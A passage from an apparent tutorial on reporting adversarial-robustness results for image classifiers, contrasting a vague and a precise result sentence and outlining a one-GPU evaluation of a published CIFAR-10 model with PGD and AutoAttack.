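The 95% interval for the worst-case accuracy runs from 0.8% to 2.3%. Noise caused the model to misclassify nine photographs it had classified correctly but corrected five of its mistakes, so accuracy fell by only four photographs. PGD succeeded on one photograph where AutoAttack failed, so the worst-case accuracy is slightly lower than the accuracy under either attack alone. If accuracy fell to 0.1% at 2/255 and to zero at 4/255, the report should give those figures too, because they show that the result doesn't depend on the choice of 1/255.

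### One result, two sentences

Athalye and colleagues recommend specific, testable claims, and their example gives the accuracy, norm, ε and attacker's access in one sentence. The example leaves out the data set, the number of images and the pixel scale. Without the scale, a reader has to guess that the ε of 0.031 means about 8/255.

Here is a bad sentence about the invented result:

> Our attack fools MobileNetV2 98.1% of the time, so the model has no robustness to adversarial examples.

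And a good one:

> MobileNetV2 correctly classified at most 1.4% of 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet validation photographs (95% interval 0.8% to 2.3%) when a white-box attacker could change each pixel value by up to 1/255 of its range (ℓ∞). It correctly classified 72.0% without an attack and 71.6% under random noise of the same size.

They differ in several ways.

- The 98.1% counts only the 720 photographs that the model got right at first, and the bad sentence doesn't mention this. The good sentence gives accuracy over all 1,000, and a reader can work out the success rate from the two accuracies.
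- The bad sentence has no budget. At a large enough ε, every model would do this badly.
- "Our attack" could mean one that uses the model's weights or one that only sees its answers. "White-box" settles that.
- A rate of 98.1% could come from 53 successes in 54 tries. The good sentence gives the number of photographs, how the evaluator chose them, and the interval.
- Without the noise figure, a reader can't rule out that MobileNetV2 fails on any image with slightly altered pixels.
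- "At most" leaves room for a stronger attack to lower the figure. It matters little at 1.4%, but a lot for a defence that claims 60%.
- "No robustness to adversarial examples" covers every norm, budget and kind of image. The experiment tested one norm on one data set, and a few photographs survived.

The attack settings don't fit in the sentence, so they belong in the table's caption or the paragraph below it.

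### A version for one GPU

A student can do a respectable evaluation in an afternoon by testing a published CIFAR-10 model instead of training one. The RobustBench library loads such a model in a couple of lines of code. The model listed as Carmon2019Unlabeled is a suitable choice, with 59.53% robust accuracy at 8/255 on the full test set.

The number of images is the most important detail to get right. In an example by Croce and colleagues, two of AutoAttack's four attacks reduce this model's accuracy to 52% on 50 images. This is lower than its accuracy under the full AutoAttack on 10,000 images, even though the two attacks are a weaker test. The 50 images were probably harder than average, and the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 65%.

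With 1,000 images, the margin is about 3 points. A full AutoAttack run on all 10,000 images takes roughly 12 hours for a network of this size on a Tesla V100, an older data-centre GPU, so 1,000 should take a little over an hour. The minimum version is then:

- 1,000 test images from a recorded seed, with ℓ∞ and ε = 8/255 on a 0-to-1 scale
- clean accuracy and one draw of random-sign noise
- FGSM, PGD with 50 steps and a few restarts, and the standard AutoAttack
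- robust accuracy from the per-image worst case, with its interval
- the code, the image list and the name of the model

The student can also use the published score to check their code. A result of 45% or 75% would almost certainly mean a mistake, perhaps in the pixel scale or the order of the labels. If even an hour is too long, the student can drop some of the attacks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a quarter of the test images and left out FAB, and its scores were only about half a percent above the official ones. This suggests that a shorter test is adequate for ordinary adversarially trained models, but it could overstate the robustness of an unusual defence by much more.

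This version can't distinguish two models whose scores are a point or two apart, even with a paired test, unless the models fail on nearly the same images. Its result applies to one norm and one budget and is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so it can't show that the model is safe from attack. It also can't establish that a new defence works, so if the student adds their own component and the score rises from 60% to 65%, the next step is to write an attack aimed at that component.
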